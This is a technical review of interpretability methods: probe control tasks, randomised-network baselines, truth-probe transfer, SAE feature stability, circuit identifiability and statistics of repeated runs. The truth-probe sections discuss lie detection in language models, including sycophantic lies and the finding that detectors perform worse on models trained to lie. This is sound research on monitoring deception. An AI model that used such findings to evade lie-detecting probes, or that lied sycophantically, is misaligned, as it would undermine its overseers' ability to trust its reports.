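The case for control tasks depends on the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption on GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They trained ordinary probes and also a prefix, which is a sequence of vectors placed before the text to make GPT-2 itself output the label. They then repeated the experiments on a GPT-2 with all its parameters reset to random values.

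| Method | Real task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Real task, random GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy for the same MLP probe fell from 70% to 46% when the probed model's weights were random. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily the probe can tell words apart in the representation. Hewitt and Liang's results had already suggested this. In their tables, the same linear probe scored 71% on the control task in ELMo's first layer and 65% in the second.

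The two checks also give opposite results for prompting. It is the worst of the three methods by selectivity, at 19.8 points, but looks best on the random network, because it learns almost nothing there. Li and colleagues trust the random-network check, but a prefix works through GPT-2's layers, and they suggest that random weights may prevent it from learning. If so, prompting's failure on the random network does not show how much it learns by itself on the trained one.

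Control accuracy can also be uninformative when the test items do not appear in the training set. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) probes Pythia models for the statistics of short word sequences, with no sequence in both the training and the test set. The control probe cannot predict labels for sequences outside its training set, and its R², the share of variation it explains, is negative. Selectivity, the real probe's score minus the control's, is therefore higher than the real probe's score. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count the letters in words, omits control tasks because a probe cannot memorise words that appear only in the test set. However, a powerful probe could still learn to count letters from spelling information in the activations.

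### Randomised networks as a baseline

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns its recommendation of null models into a statistical test for probes. The analyst trains the probe on the real network and on B randomised copies of it, and calculates:

p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. The paper applied the test to three properties.

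The first was the sentiment of film reviews in BERT, using 1,000 sentences and averaging activations over each one. Every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was significantly better than the randomised networks, although later layers came closer. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a random network can still preserve information about which words occur, and words like "terrible" reveal much of the sentiment.

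For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the randomised networks, and by a much smaller margin than over a baseline that always picks the most common label. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, since much of it is already in the input word vectors. The test isolates how much the trained network adds.

The third property was the latitude and longitude of places, read from their names in Pythia 160M. Here the null model kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, roughly 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, and the trained model's final layers ended about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. The two effect sizes can't be compared directly because they come from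 different layers and use different baselines. The paper describes the trained layers as only slightly better than the random ones, and a small gain in R² can amount to 25 standard deviations if the random networks barely vary.

The accuracy of a probe on an untrained baseline depends heavily on which weights are randomised. Hewitt and Liang's baseline kept ELMo's trained word vectors, and a linear probe on it tagged 96.3% of words correctly, less than a percentage point below the real model. A linear probe reached only 39% on the GPT-2 that Li and colleagues reset completely. The studies differ in other ways, but most of the gap probably comes from the word vectors. A baseline that keeps them tests what training added in the layers above, while a full reset tests what training added anywhere in the network.

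### Decodable, easy to decode, and used

Much of the dispute comes from treating three different claims as one.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The property can be decoded | The best available probe, tested on new examples and compared with label frequencies | Whether the network did anything beyond passing on its input |
| The property is easy to decode | Selectivity of a small probe, description length, comparison with a randomised network | Whether later layers read it |
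| The model uses the property | Changing the activations and measuring the change in the output | Whether the change affected only that property |

Pimentel and colleagues are right if the claim is that a representation contains information about a property, since a weak probe only gives a looser bound on that information. Hewitt and Liang's tests make more sense if the claim is that the property is easy to read from the representation. Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That is reasonable if "encodes" means that the property is easy to read, but an untrained recurrent network had a selectivity of 20.6, so high selectivity does not show that the layer learned anything.

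No accuracy score, however well controlled, supports the third claim, because information from the input often stays in the residual stream whether or not later layers need it. A probe that reads the length of a word from layer 10 may be reading something that no layer after the first has used. Amnesic probing, which the dead salmon paper also discusses, addresses this by removing information about a property from the activations and checking whether the model's predictions change. Removing only the direction that one probe found is not enough, because a new probe might recover the property from the remaining directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

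### Control probes in 2026

Many recent papers use a simpler control that shuffles the labels across examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) probes 13 models for a property with three possible values. Its probes reached 69% to 91% accuracy on the real labels and about 33%, or chance, on shuffled ones. That confirms the evaluation does not leak answers. But shuffled labels have no pattern that carries over to the test set, so this control, unlike Hewitt and Liang's, cannot reveal a probe that memorises words.

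Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, controlled for a shortcut specific to their task. They took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and inserted each one into a run in which the model had to answer immediately. An activation counts as "recovering" if the model then answers correctly. A linear probe predicted this label with an average AUROC of 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B over 25 tasks. However, activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so the probe might only detect an activation's position in the reasoning.

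Their first control gives every activation at the same position one random label, which a probe can learn only by detecting position. Probes scored about 0.61 on this control in Llama and 0.60 in Qwen. The second control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so the best a probe can do is learn each position's success rate. Probes scored 0.55 and 0.53 on it. On average, the real probes therefore detect much more than position. The one unclear case among the 50 is Qwen's probe on a task about judging causes, which scored 0.52, slightly below the first control.

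Mehrafarin and Konstas also checked whether the probes are reproducible. They trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the weight vectors. The least similar pair typically had a cosine similarity of 0.82 in Llama and 0.84 in Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the difference between the average recovering and average failed activation. The weights also pointed far from that difference, because a classifier uses some numbers in the activation only to cancel noise. Suppose one number is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, even though the second does not differ between the classes. The difference in averages is therefore a better direction to interpret or steer with than the probe's weights.

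In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) steered six models on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, by adding a vector to their activations. The vector was the average activation on prompts with worked examples of the task, minus the average on prompts without them. In 10 of the 72 combinations of model and task, steering worked even though the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into token scores at earlier layers, could not find the answer in the unsteered activations. Nadaf used control probes to follow up this result.

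The answer may have been present in a form that the logit lens cannot read. Nadaf trained MLP probes to predict it, tested them on inputs absent from training, and trained control probes on inputs paired with shuffled answers. A prediction counted as correct if the answer was among the probe's top ten guesses. Of the 591 probes that got at least 95% of their training examples right, 426 (72%) scored below 10% on new inputs, so they had memorised the training examples. The 591 may include control probes, which can do little except memorise, so the share that memorised may be lower among the real probes.

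| Model and task | Real probe | Control probe | Selectivity | Accuracy with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct, first letter of a word | 0.91 | 0.35 | +0.57 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, country's capital | 0.40 | 0.13 | +0.27 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first letter of a word | 0.33 | 0.31 | +0.02 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct, colour of an object | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, synonym | 0.05 | 0.04 | +0.01 | 0.44 |

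The probes recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, including the first two in the table. Some of these successes are based on few inputs. The capitals test had 18 new countries, each in eight phrasings, so a selectivity of 0.27 amounts to about five countries.

The control was most useful on object colours. Without it, Nadaf would have reported that all six models represent the colours in a readable form, since real probes scored 0.82 to 0.88 in each. But the control probes scored 0.88 to 0.99, because there are only about eight colours and ten guesses can cover nearly all of them without using the input.

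Nadaf treats the other five cases as the strongest evidence that steering can work where no decoder finds the answer. Three are object colours, where the control scored so high that the real probe had almost no room to beat it. A fourth is synonyms, where most new inputs have answers that were not among the probe's training labels. Plurals have the same problem. In the base version of Gemma 2 9B, the logit lens had the right plural among its top ten tokens 80% of the time, while the MLP probe never did. These failures reflect the design of the probing task at least as much as the model's activations. Of the five cases, only the first-letter case in Llama 3.1 8B avoids both problems.

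## Whether a probe finds the same thing on another dataset

A probe can track the wrong property even if it has not memorised its training data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. A single SAE feature told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, and an ordinary probe also responded most to punctuation. Such a probe would pass a control task because it is simple and works on held-out texts from the same source, so only texts whose endings don't follow this pattern would reveal the problem.

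Truth is the best-studied case, because a probe that could read it from activations might reveal when a model asserts something it represents as false. Researchers train these probes on lists of true and false statements, in which truth usually correlates with other properties, such as how probable the text is. For statements like "The city of Paris is in France", Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the statement. For the negated versions the correlation was −0.63, because the model gives "France" a high probability even after "The city of Paris is not in".

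### Probes that failed on negation

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier truth probe, a small MLP, on LLaMA 30B. They trained it on statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, then tested it on scientific facts, a topic not in the training data. It classified 81% to 83% correctly, depending on the layer. When they negated the facts, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so this one partly accounted for negation but still misclassified most statements. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned something that accompanies truth in the training data.

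Marks and Tegmark responded by testing simpler, unambiguous statements on larger models. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers ("x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y") correctly classified over 95% of statements about Spanish vocabulary in the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on non-factual text to tell likely final words from unlikely ones. These probes did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be improbable, so the truth probes cannot be detecting only text probability. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, as expected if it cancels features whose correlation with truth reverses between the two.

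In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negation with two directions:

activation = μ + τ·g + τ·p·q

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction g separates true from false in both kinds of statement, while q reverses under negation. True and false affirmative statements therefore differ along g + q, and negated ones along g − q. If a probe points along g + q, the sign of its answers on negated statements depends on:

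(g + q) · (g − q) = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖²

Suppose a model represents truth along a general direction g and a second direction q that reverses sign for negated statements. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns g + q, but truth in negated statements lies along g − q. The dot product of the two is |g|² − |q|². If g has length 1 and q has length 2, this is −3, and the probe gets negated statements backwards. Training on both kinds of statement makes it possible to isolate g. The classifier in "Truth is Universal" (Bürger et al., 2024), trained on simple statements, detected lies in 52 scenarios that were more realistic than its training data with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

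### Later tests

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) repeated this analysis at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layer 7, q explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and g about 10%. The two were about equal in layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, and g explained more than q in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing. A probe trained on affirmative city statements was nearly perfect on its own test set from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 it got negated statements almost exactly backwards, which its test accuracy did not reveal.

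Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested more kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B. The five basic types were definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They added sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user, and an "expectation-inverted" set, in which the prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement counts as the lie. *Social Priors* (2026) applied Bürger's method to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

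| Study | Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poulis and colleagues | City facts, layers 4–10 | Negated city facts | about 0 |
| Poulis and colleagues | One-step arithmetic | City facts, their negations and conjunctions | 0.96 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Counting over two cities | Counting over five cities | 0.57 |
| Ying and colleagues | One of the five truth types | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | about 0.55 |
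| Ying and colleagues | Expectation-inverted lies | The five truth types | about 0.28 |
| *Social Priors* | City facts and translations, with negations | 200 other statements, in 15 fine-tuned models | 0.94–1.00 |

A probe trained on the five-city task itself scored 0.82, so the 0.57 does not mean the information is missing. The 0.28 partly reflects the labels, because a probe that learned to classify true statements as lies should do badly where true statements are labeled honest.

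A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positive cases. At a 1% false positive rate, the probe in *Social Priors* caught a median of 50% of them. Detection also depends on whether a model was prompted or trained to lie. *Did You Lie?* tested detectors on models prompted to lie and on 13 models trained to lie. Prompted lies were easier to detect in more capable models, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie.

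Related probes predict whether a model's own answer to a question is right. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained such probes on seven datasets, mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes transferred among three sets of factual questions but mostly failed to transfer between those and biology or mathematics. *DRIFT* (2026), which used the same model, reports good transfer among four datasets, so transfer depends a good deal on the pair of datasets, and perhaps on the detector's design. Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes, trained on reasoning activations, fall in between. In Llama 3.1 8B they averaged 0.84 on their own task and 0.66 on the other 24.

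*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that superficial rewording made truth probes perform worse across several models, datasets and types of probe.

### How much the direction itself varies

Many researchers interpret the direction of a probe's weights or use it to steer the model, but two probes with the same accuracy can have very different directions.

For a linear probe, a new random seed should matter little. Logistic regression with the usual L2 penalty has a single optimum, so training to convergence reaches it from any starting point. MLP probes have no such guarantee. New training data matter much more. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten probes trained on different samples of 500 examples from the same data had an average pairwise cosine similarity of only 0.25. Mehrafarin and Konstas's retrained probes agreed much better, but any two versions of a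 probe shared three quarters of their training questions. The AUROC of these probes typically varied by only about 0.01 between folds of questions.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) explains why a probe's accuracy can be steady while its direction is not. The paper trains probes with 2,049 parameters on only 64 examples, so many different boundaries can separate the examples. It therefore resamples the training pairs 200 times and calls a direction stable if the resampled directions have an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original.

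The layer and the prompt also change a probe's direction. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts pointed in different directions in the early layers and in more similar directions in the late ones. Putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement made the probe for simple facts almost perpendicular to the one trained without it, but differently worded instructions gave similar probes.

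### Two directions, the same answers

When activations are correlated, probes can have different directions and still give nearly the same answers. Suppose an activation has two numbers that are nearly equal in every training example. Probe A multiplies them by 2 and −1 and adds the results, while probe B does the same with −1 and 2. For both probes, a positive total means "true".

| Statement | Activation | Probe A | Probe B |
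|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 2.1) | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| True | (1, 0.9) | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| False | (−1, −0.9) | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| False | (−2, −2.1) | −1.9 | −2.2 |

Both probes classify every statement correctly, yet their cosine similarity is −0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions. They agree on this dataset because its activations hardly vary along the direction on which the probes differ. On another dataset, where the two coordinates of an activation differ, the probes can disagree. For example, an activation of (1, −1) scores 3 on probe A and −3 on probe B.

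Ying and colleagues therefore compare probes with a cosine weighted by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. For the four statements above it is 0.98. Across pairs of datasets, this correlation explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The 98% is less surprising than it looks, because one probe in each pair was trained on the test domain and was nearly perfect there, so agreeing with it is almost the same as being right. The measure can explain a failure afterwards but cannot predict one in a domain that has no labels.

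Azizian and colleagues found that most pairs of probes had an ordinary cosine below 0.5, and that probes with an L1 penalty used almost disjoint sets of activation numbers. Both can happen even when probes give the same answers. For example, an L1 penalty tends to keep one of two nearly identical numbers and drop the other. This weakens one of their arguments, but the failures of transfer do not depend on it.

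*Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) applied the weighted cosine to a detector of AI-generated images. The overall decision boundary was reproducible over five refits, but when the detector combined eight directions, the individual directions varied between refits. This resembles the SAE features that share a subspace but divide it differently.

Marks and Tegmark's results partly support the earlier advice to steer with the difference between class averages. They added probe directions to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false statements and measured how far the model shifted towards classifying them as true, where 0 is no effect and 1 is its usual confidence in true statements. With probes trained on city facts, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference in averages scored 0.77, although the two classified about equally well. However, the difference in averages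 between likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, so a strong effect does not prove that a direction represents truth.

### Probes built on SAE features

SAE features might transfer better, since a feature for a concept should respond to it in any setting. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma 2 9B with public SAEs, comparing sparse probes, trained on only the features that best separate the two classes, with logistic regression on the raw activations. They tested both methods on eight tasks with shifted data, in which prompts were translated into another language, names were altered, or examples were harder but of the same kind.

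The SAE probes often did worse than the ordinary ones. The clearest case was detecting the phrase "living room". One feature, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French. Across translations of the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and did not activate on the French one. Its description was accurate for the English text but broader than what the feature responded to.

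They also had a language model rank features by relevance and removed the ones that seemed spurious. This raised AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, far less than the drop caused by the shift. Most of the drop therefore came from relevant features that did not carry over to the new data.

### What transfer can rule out

When a probe transfers to a second dataset, this rules out an alternative explanation only if the alternative property's correlation with the label differs between the datasets. In Marks and Tegmark's data, text probability correlates with truth at 0.85 for city statements and 0.95 for Spanish vocabulary. A probe that detected only text probability could transfer between these two datasets, so such transfer is weak evidence that a probe detects truth. Transfer from city statements to their negations is much stronger evidence, because the correlation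 reverses for the negations. None of their datasets separates truth from common belief, as Marks and Tegmark acknowledge, but a list of popular misconceptions would.

A probe may fail to transfer even if the model has a common direction, because the probe may have learned a mixture of that direction and features peculiar to its training set. Ying and colleagues argue that a common direction exists because a single probe trained on all their domains did well on all of them. But a joint probe could instead be a sum of task-specific directions, since Azizian and colleagues found that adding up the weights of probes trained separately on each task worked about as well as training on all the tasks together. Azizian and colleagues' joint probes did substantially worse in a harder test, on a domain left out of training.

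A direction that works in every domain may still play no part in the model's answers. When Ying and colleagues steered along their general direction, the model's preference for correct answers fell slightly, while steering along domain-specific directions raised it. Replying to a reader of a summary of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger accepted that the paper's general direction might be a combination of other features, and said that only tests on many more kinds of data could confidently rule this out.

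## What a stability test would require of a mechanistic claim

Bürger's reply raises the question of how many tests, and of what kind, a claim about a model's internals should have to pass. The answer depends on the claim, so the analyst has to state the claim precisely first. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a way to do this.

### Stating a claim as queries, explanations and errors

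The framework treats an explanation as a simpler model that stands in for the network and answers questions about it. Anyone who proposes one has to make three choices:

- The queries, which are the questions the explanation must answer, and how much each one counts. "What does the model output on this prompt?" is a query, and so is "What would it output if this head's activation were zero?"
- The admissible explanations, such as all linear probes or all subsets of edges.
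- The error measure, which scores how far the explanation's answer is from the network's.

An explanation e is then as good as its average error over the queries q:

L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

The question is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation minimizes L, up to harmless symmetries. Familiar scores fit this form. For a circuit, for example, the queries are about the model's predictions, the admissible explanations are sets of edges with everything else ablated, and the error is often the KL divergence.

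A claim can go wrong in four ways, and they need different remedies.

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Two samples of prompts give different circuits | More prompts or runs, and intervals |
| Poor fit | A linear probe for a property that needs a curved boundary | A wider class of explanations |
| Non-identifiability | Two circuits reproduce the behaviour equally well | More varied interventions, or a narrower class |
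| Measuring something other than what is claimed | A probe reads a property, and the paper concludes that the network computes it | Measure what the claim is about, or weaken the claim |

One experiment in the same paper shows two of these failures together. It used a BERT with random weights and 300 film reviews, and deliberately left out any correction for multiple tests. Some components of the activations correlated with the reviews' sentiment at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations but would not affect the probe's accuracy, which is real even though it cannot reflect anything the network learned.

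A small example from the paper's appendix shows that more data does not help with non-identifiability. An input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Ablating a component sets it to 0. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all give the right output on every input. Choosing the smallest circuit leaves {A} and {B} tied, and no other rule that treats A and B alike can break the tie.

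The analyst can break the tie by also forcing A or B to a particular value. When B is forced to 1, the model always outputs 1, but the circuit {A} wrongly predicts 0 whenever X is 0 because it leaves B out. The table gives the errors when X is 1 half the time and the five queries (the normal run, and A or B forced to 0 or 1) count equally.

| Circuit | Error on the normal run | Average error over all five queries |
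|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| A only | 0 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

Adding a query can rule out an explanation that fitted perfectly, but it can't make an imperfect one fit perfectly, so removing queries can't make a question identifiable. In a real network, it is hard to know which interventions to add, because redundant routes may be active only in some contexts. The framework requires researchers to state their choice of queries and candidates, but it doesn't stop them from choosing ones that favour a preferred explanation.

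### The stability principle

In *Veridical Data Science*, the statisticians Yu and Kumbier (2019) make a broader version of the same demand. They define stability by a target (the result of interest), a set of perturbations, and a metric for how much the target moves. The perturbations are changes to the data or the analysis that another competent analyst could justify, including different ways to clean the data and to turn the scientific question into a measurable one. The analyst first discards models that predict poorly, then computes the target under every remaining combination of perturbations, reports the spread (for example from the 10th to the 90th percentile), and interprets only results that hold across all of them. Choosing the perturbations takes judgement, so Yu and Kumbier want analysts to defend their choices in writing, where others can dispute them. *Veridical Data Science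 for Medical Foundation Models* (2024) reports that analysts' judgement calls in several biomedical applications changed results about as much as bootstrapping did, so perturbing the analysis matters as well as resampling the data.

### A different test for each kind of claim

The table applies these ideas to the claims that interpretability papers most often make.

| Claim | What to vary | What to compare | Null model or control |
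|---|---|---|---|
| This direction exists | SAE seed, order of the data, training text | Decoder cosine, and activity on the same tokens | The same SAE on a randomised network; a randomly rotated second dictionary |
| This subspace exists | The same | How much of one run's vectors the other run's subspace captures | Random subspaces of the same dimension |
| This dictionary is complete | Seed, dictionary size, training text (including rare kinds) | New features that each extra run adds | A dictionary with some known features deleted, which the test should flag |
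| These edges form the circuit | Prompts, ablation value, metric, cut-off, search method | How often each edge returns; overlap at equal circuit size | Random edge sets of the same size; circuits for other tasks |
| This is the mechanism | Kinds of intervention, families of prompts | Predictions for interventions that played no part in the search | The best rival explanation; a model trained to work differently |
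| The property is decodable | Labelled sample, dataset, wording | Accuracy where likely confounds reverse | Randomised networks; a control task |
| The model uses the property | Way of removing or swapping the property | Changes in related and unrelated outputs | Equally large changes along random directions |

Completeness is the hardest claim to test, because finding the same features again is little evidence about the ones an SAE missed. Ecologists handle a similar problem by catching, marking and releasing some fish, then estimating the population from the share of marked fish in a second catch. If two SAEs with 32,768 features each share 42% of them, the same arithmetic gives 32,768 / 0.42, or about 78,000 features in total. The method assumes every fish is equally easy to catch. But features differed greatly in how often they turned up across Paulo and Belrose's nine runs, which makes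 the estimate too low. Features that are only rotated versions of one another count more than once, which makes it too high. I would not trust the number, but it illustrates how far one dictionary may be from a full list.

A claim about the mechanism requires the most assumptions. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), Lin and Liu argue that researchers should state them. They list three for the IOI circuit: the circuit contains every route to the answer, patching does not switch on parallel routes, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. Faithfulness scores test none of these directly. Lin and Liu also ask researchers to test or stress at least one assumption and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. They say that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the possibility of parallel routes, which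 seems unfair, because Wang and colleagues reported that other heads took over when they ablated the name movers. But this finding contradicts the second assumption, and a list of assumptions would have made that obvious to readers.

### What counts as one observation

An interval describes only the kind of variation that the experiment sampled. Suppose that a feature's effect varies between SAE training runs with a standard deviation of 0.10, and between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.30. With S runs and P prompts, and ignoring any interaction between the two, the standard error of the average is:

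√(0.10²/S + 0.30²/P)

Three runs and 1,000 prompts give an error of 0.059. Using ten times as many prompts lowers it only to 0.058, while using four times as many runs lowers it to 0.030. With a single SAE, treating 1,000 prompts or a million tokens as independent evidence would give a tiny error that applies only to that SAE.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) is a good example of how to report this, although it is not an interpretability paper. It studies whether a student model picks up a trait from data that a teacher model generated. Its intervals come from five training seeds, and it states that a seed sets the student's starting weights and the order of its training data, while all five seeds share one generated dataset. Readers can therefore tell that the intervals leave out whatever would change if the teacher generated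 new data.

Averages over seeds can also hide bad runs. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, a map for refusal built from 16 prompts had average recovery scores between 99% and 108% in each of five seeds, but the worst of its 500 runs scored 44%. For a map built from 10 questions on another task, the seed averages ranged from 14% to 65%. Seed 0 used the first prompts in the list, while the other seeds drew theirs at random, and in the sentiment task its small subsets contained only positive reviews.

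To measure how much an SAE feature matters, researchers usually switch it off at the token where it is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token depends on the SAE, so results can vary without anyone deliberately changing where the effect is measured. Noël trained six TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting weights and changed one setting in each, so that a given feature number started as the same direction in all six. Two SAEs had the feature's peak on the same token in only 13.9% of comparisons, against 3.5% for random picks among the tokens where the feature was active. Agreement was 18.1% with a quarter as much text, and it fell because more text offers more places for a peak.

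To measure the consequences, Noël used a coefficient from the theory of psychological testing:

Eρ² = v_f / (v_f + v_fs + v_e/n)

Here v_f is the variance between features, v_fs is the variance from SAEs disagreeing about particular features, v_e is the remaining noise and n is the number of SAEs. The coefficient estimates how stable a ranking of features would be if the SAE changed. When every SAE used its own peak tokens, the disagreement term was 7.6% of the variance and the coefficient was 0.74. When all six used the same tokens, the disagreement was indistinguishable from zero and the coefficient was 0.87. In Gemma-3-1B, the disagreement similarly fell from 11.9% to 2.4%. The samples are small, at 93 and 53 features, and all six SAEs had the feature active on the shared tokens, which probably makes agreement easier. Even so, someone comparing two SAEs at their own peak tokens would often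 be comparing different tokens without knowing it.

Herbert Clark raised this problem in psychology in 1973. He criticised language studies that generalised from a few words to all words while treating only the participants as a sample.

### How many runs

Suppose a feature reappears in three out of three retrained SAEs. If its true reappearance probability is p, the chance of this is p³. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p solves p³ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.37, so a feature that returns less than half the time could produce this result. For n successes out of n, the bound is 0.05^(1/n).

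| Runs, all with a match | Lower bound on reappearance probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

Showing that a feature returns at least 95% of the time therefore requires 59 matches in 59 runs, or 92 in 93 if it misses once. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it has a match in 91 of 95 other SAEs. That gives an estimated return rate of about 0.96, but the lower bound is only about 0.91.

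The bound of 0.37 is pessimistic if the analyst knows something about the rest of the dictionary. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main TopK SAE, about half of all features were stable and a tenth were unstable. Among features in a similar dictionary that match in three out of three runs, roughly four in five should be stable. This estimate assumes that the new SAE resembles the old one and that the feature is typical, not one the analyst picked because it was unusual.

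Comparisons with random networks have a similar limit. If training had added nothing relevant, the trained network would be as likely as any of its B randomised copies to get the highest score, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). With 10 copies the minimum is 0.09, so the result would not be significant at the usual 0.05 level even if the trained network outscored every copy. With 20 copies it is 0.048. With 100 copies, the trained network can score below four of them and still have a p-value of 5/101, just under 0.05.

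Studies often use far fewer runs. *CircuitKIT* measures a circuit's stability by repeating the search on three samples of data, which gives three pairs to compare. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the mean and standard deviation of three seeds. A standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the reported one.

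### Testing thousands of features at once

If an analyst tests all 32,768 features of an SAE for a link with some label, and none of them has one, about 1,640 will still reach p < 0.05. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Since a test with B random networks can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), this correction would take more than 655,000 random networks. Comparing each feature with the highest-scoring feature in each random network needs far fewer. A feature that scores higher than the best one in each of 19 random networks has a corrected p-value of 0.05, however large the dictionary is.

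It is also possible to tolerate some false discoveries as long as their share stays small. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this for the sentiment of 4,096 film review sentences, using an SAE on Pythia 70M. The method gives every feature a decoy, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but no link to sentiment of its own. A logistic regression then uses features and decoys together, and each feature's score is:

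W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its decoy|

For a feature with no real link to sentiment, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features below −t therefore estimates how many of those above t are false. The method picks the smallest cut-off t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar's cut-off was 0.158, and 129 features passed. At most 11 can have scored below −0.158, because 12/129 is 0.093 and 13/129 would exceed the limit.

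Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active features, so rare features could not be selected. The method's guarantee requires knowing how the features are distributed. Enkhbayar generated the decoys as if the features were normally distributed, although one of the highest-scoring features was active on only 5% of the inputs. Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the tested features carry no sentiment signal, but failing to pass the test is weak evidence of that. The selected features had scores 5.4 times as large as the typical size of the others' scores, but this does not validate the selection, because it was based on the same scores. The study used one seed, and a second random draw of decoys might have led to a somewhat different selection.

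Some studies don't need to correct for multiple comparisons. The subliminal learning paper doesn't, because its claim is about whether traits pass between models in general, and it treats each trait as one replication. It warns against reading any single trait's interval as a significant finding. Interpretability papers, by contrast, often test thousands of features and then describe the best few.

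### How arbitrary the thresholds are

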